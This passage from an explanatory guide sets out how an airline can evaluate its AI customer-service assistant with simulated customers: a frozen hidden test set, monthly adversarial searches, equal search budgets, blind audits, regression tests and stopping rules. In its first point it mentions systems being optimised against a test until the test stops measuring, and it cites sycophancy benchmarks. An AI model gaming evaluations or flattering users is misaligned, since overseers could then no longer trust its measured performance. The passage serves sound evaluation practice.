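1. **A frozen core set.** The airline writes a few hundred scenarios, fixes the model that plays the customer, and runs every version of the assistant on them. A change in the score then can't come from harder tests. The planner and the people who repair the assistant shouldn't see these scenarios, because a test stops measuring what it should once a system is optimised against it, as *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) explains. The way the airline chooses the scenarios also matters. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, froze 500 scenarios for testing sycophancy, with a fixed simulated user and an audit of each scenario. They wrote two candidates for each place and kept the one that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed,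 if it failed exactly one. If that model failed 40% of the candidates at random, it would have failed 64% of the ones they kept, so the set could be unfair to it and its relatives.

2. **A changing set.** Each month the planner looks for new failures. This protects against weaknesses that the core set misses and against a core set that has become too easy. To measure progress, the airline runs the old and new assistants on both last month's tests and this month's, which is the cross design applied to two versions of one system. Otherwise a better planner could make an improved assistant look worse.

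3. **Equal search budgets.** Every version faces the same planner, with the same number of conversations and attempts per task. The ordinary simulated user gets as many attempts as the difficult ones. This prevents extra effort from looking like extra weakness.

4. **A validity audit.** People who don't know which version they are reading check a sample of failures and a sample of passes, for errors by the simulated user as well as by the judge. If they read 100 randomly chosen failures and all of them are genuine, the airline can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reported failures are false. Reading the passes shows how many failures the judge misses.

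5. **Regression tests.** The airline saves each confirmed failure and runs it again after every change, so that a repaired fault can't return unnoticed. The pass rate on these tests is a poor measure of progress, however. Suppose the assistant fails each of 200 scenarios 30% of the time. One run produces about 60 failures. If the airline saves those 60 scenarios and runs the unchanged assistant on them again, it will fail only about 18, which looks like a 70% improvement. The airline therefore has to rerun the old assistant alongside the new one. Many of the saved tests will also be variants of the same fault. By the standard correction that Kaur describes, 500 conversations in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group carry about as much information as 147 independent ones.

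6. **A stopping rule.** Before the first round, the airline decides how many conversations each search may use and how many times it will test for improvement. If it ran ten independent tests at the usual 5% level and stopped at the first success, an assistant that never changed would have a 40% chance of passing as improved. Requiring a 0.5% level at each of the ten tests keeps the total risk to 5%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also mentions confidence sequences, a kind of interval that stays valid however often the tester looks. For its own simpler method, the candidate has to be final before anyone draws the new sample that will judge it. For the airline, this means finishing the month's repairs first and only then running the conversations that decide whether they worked.
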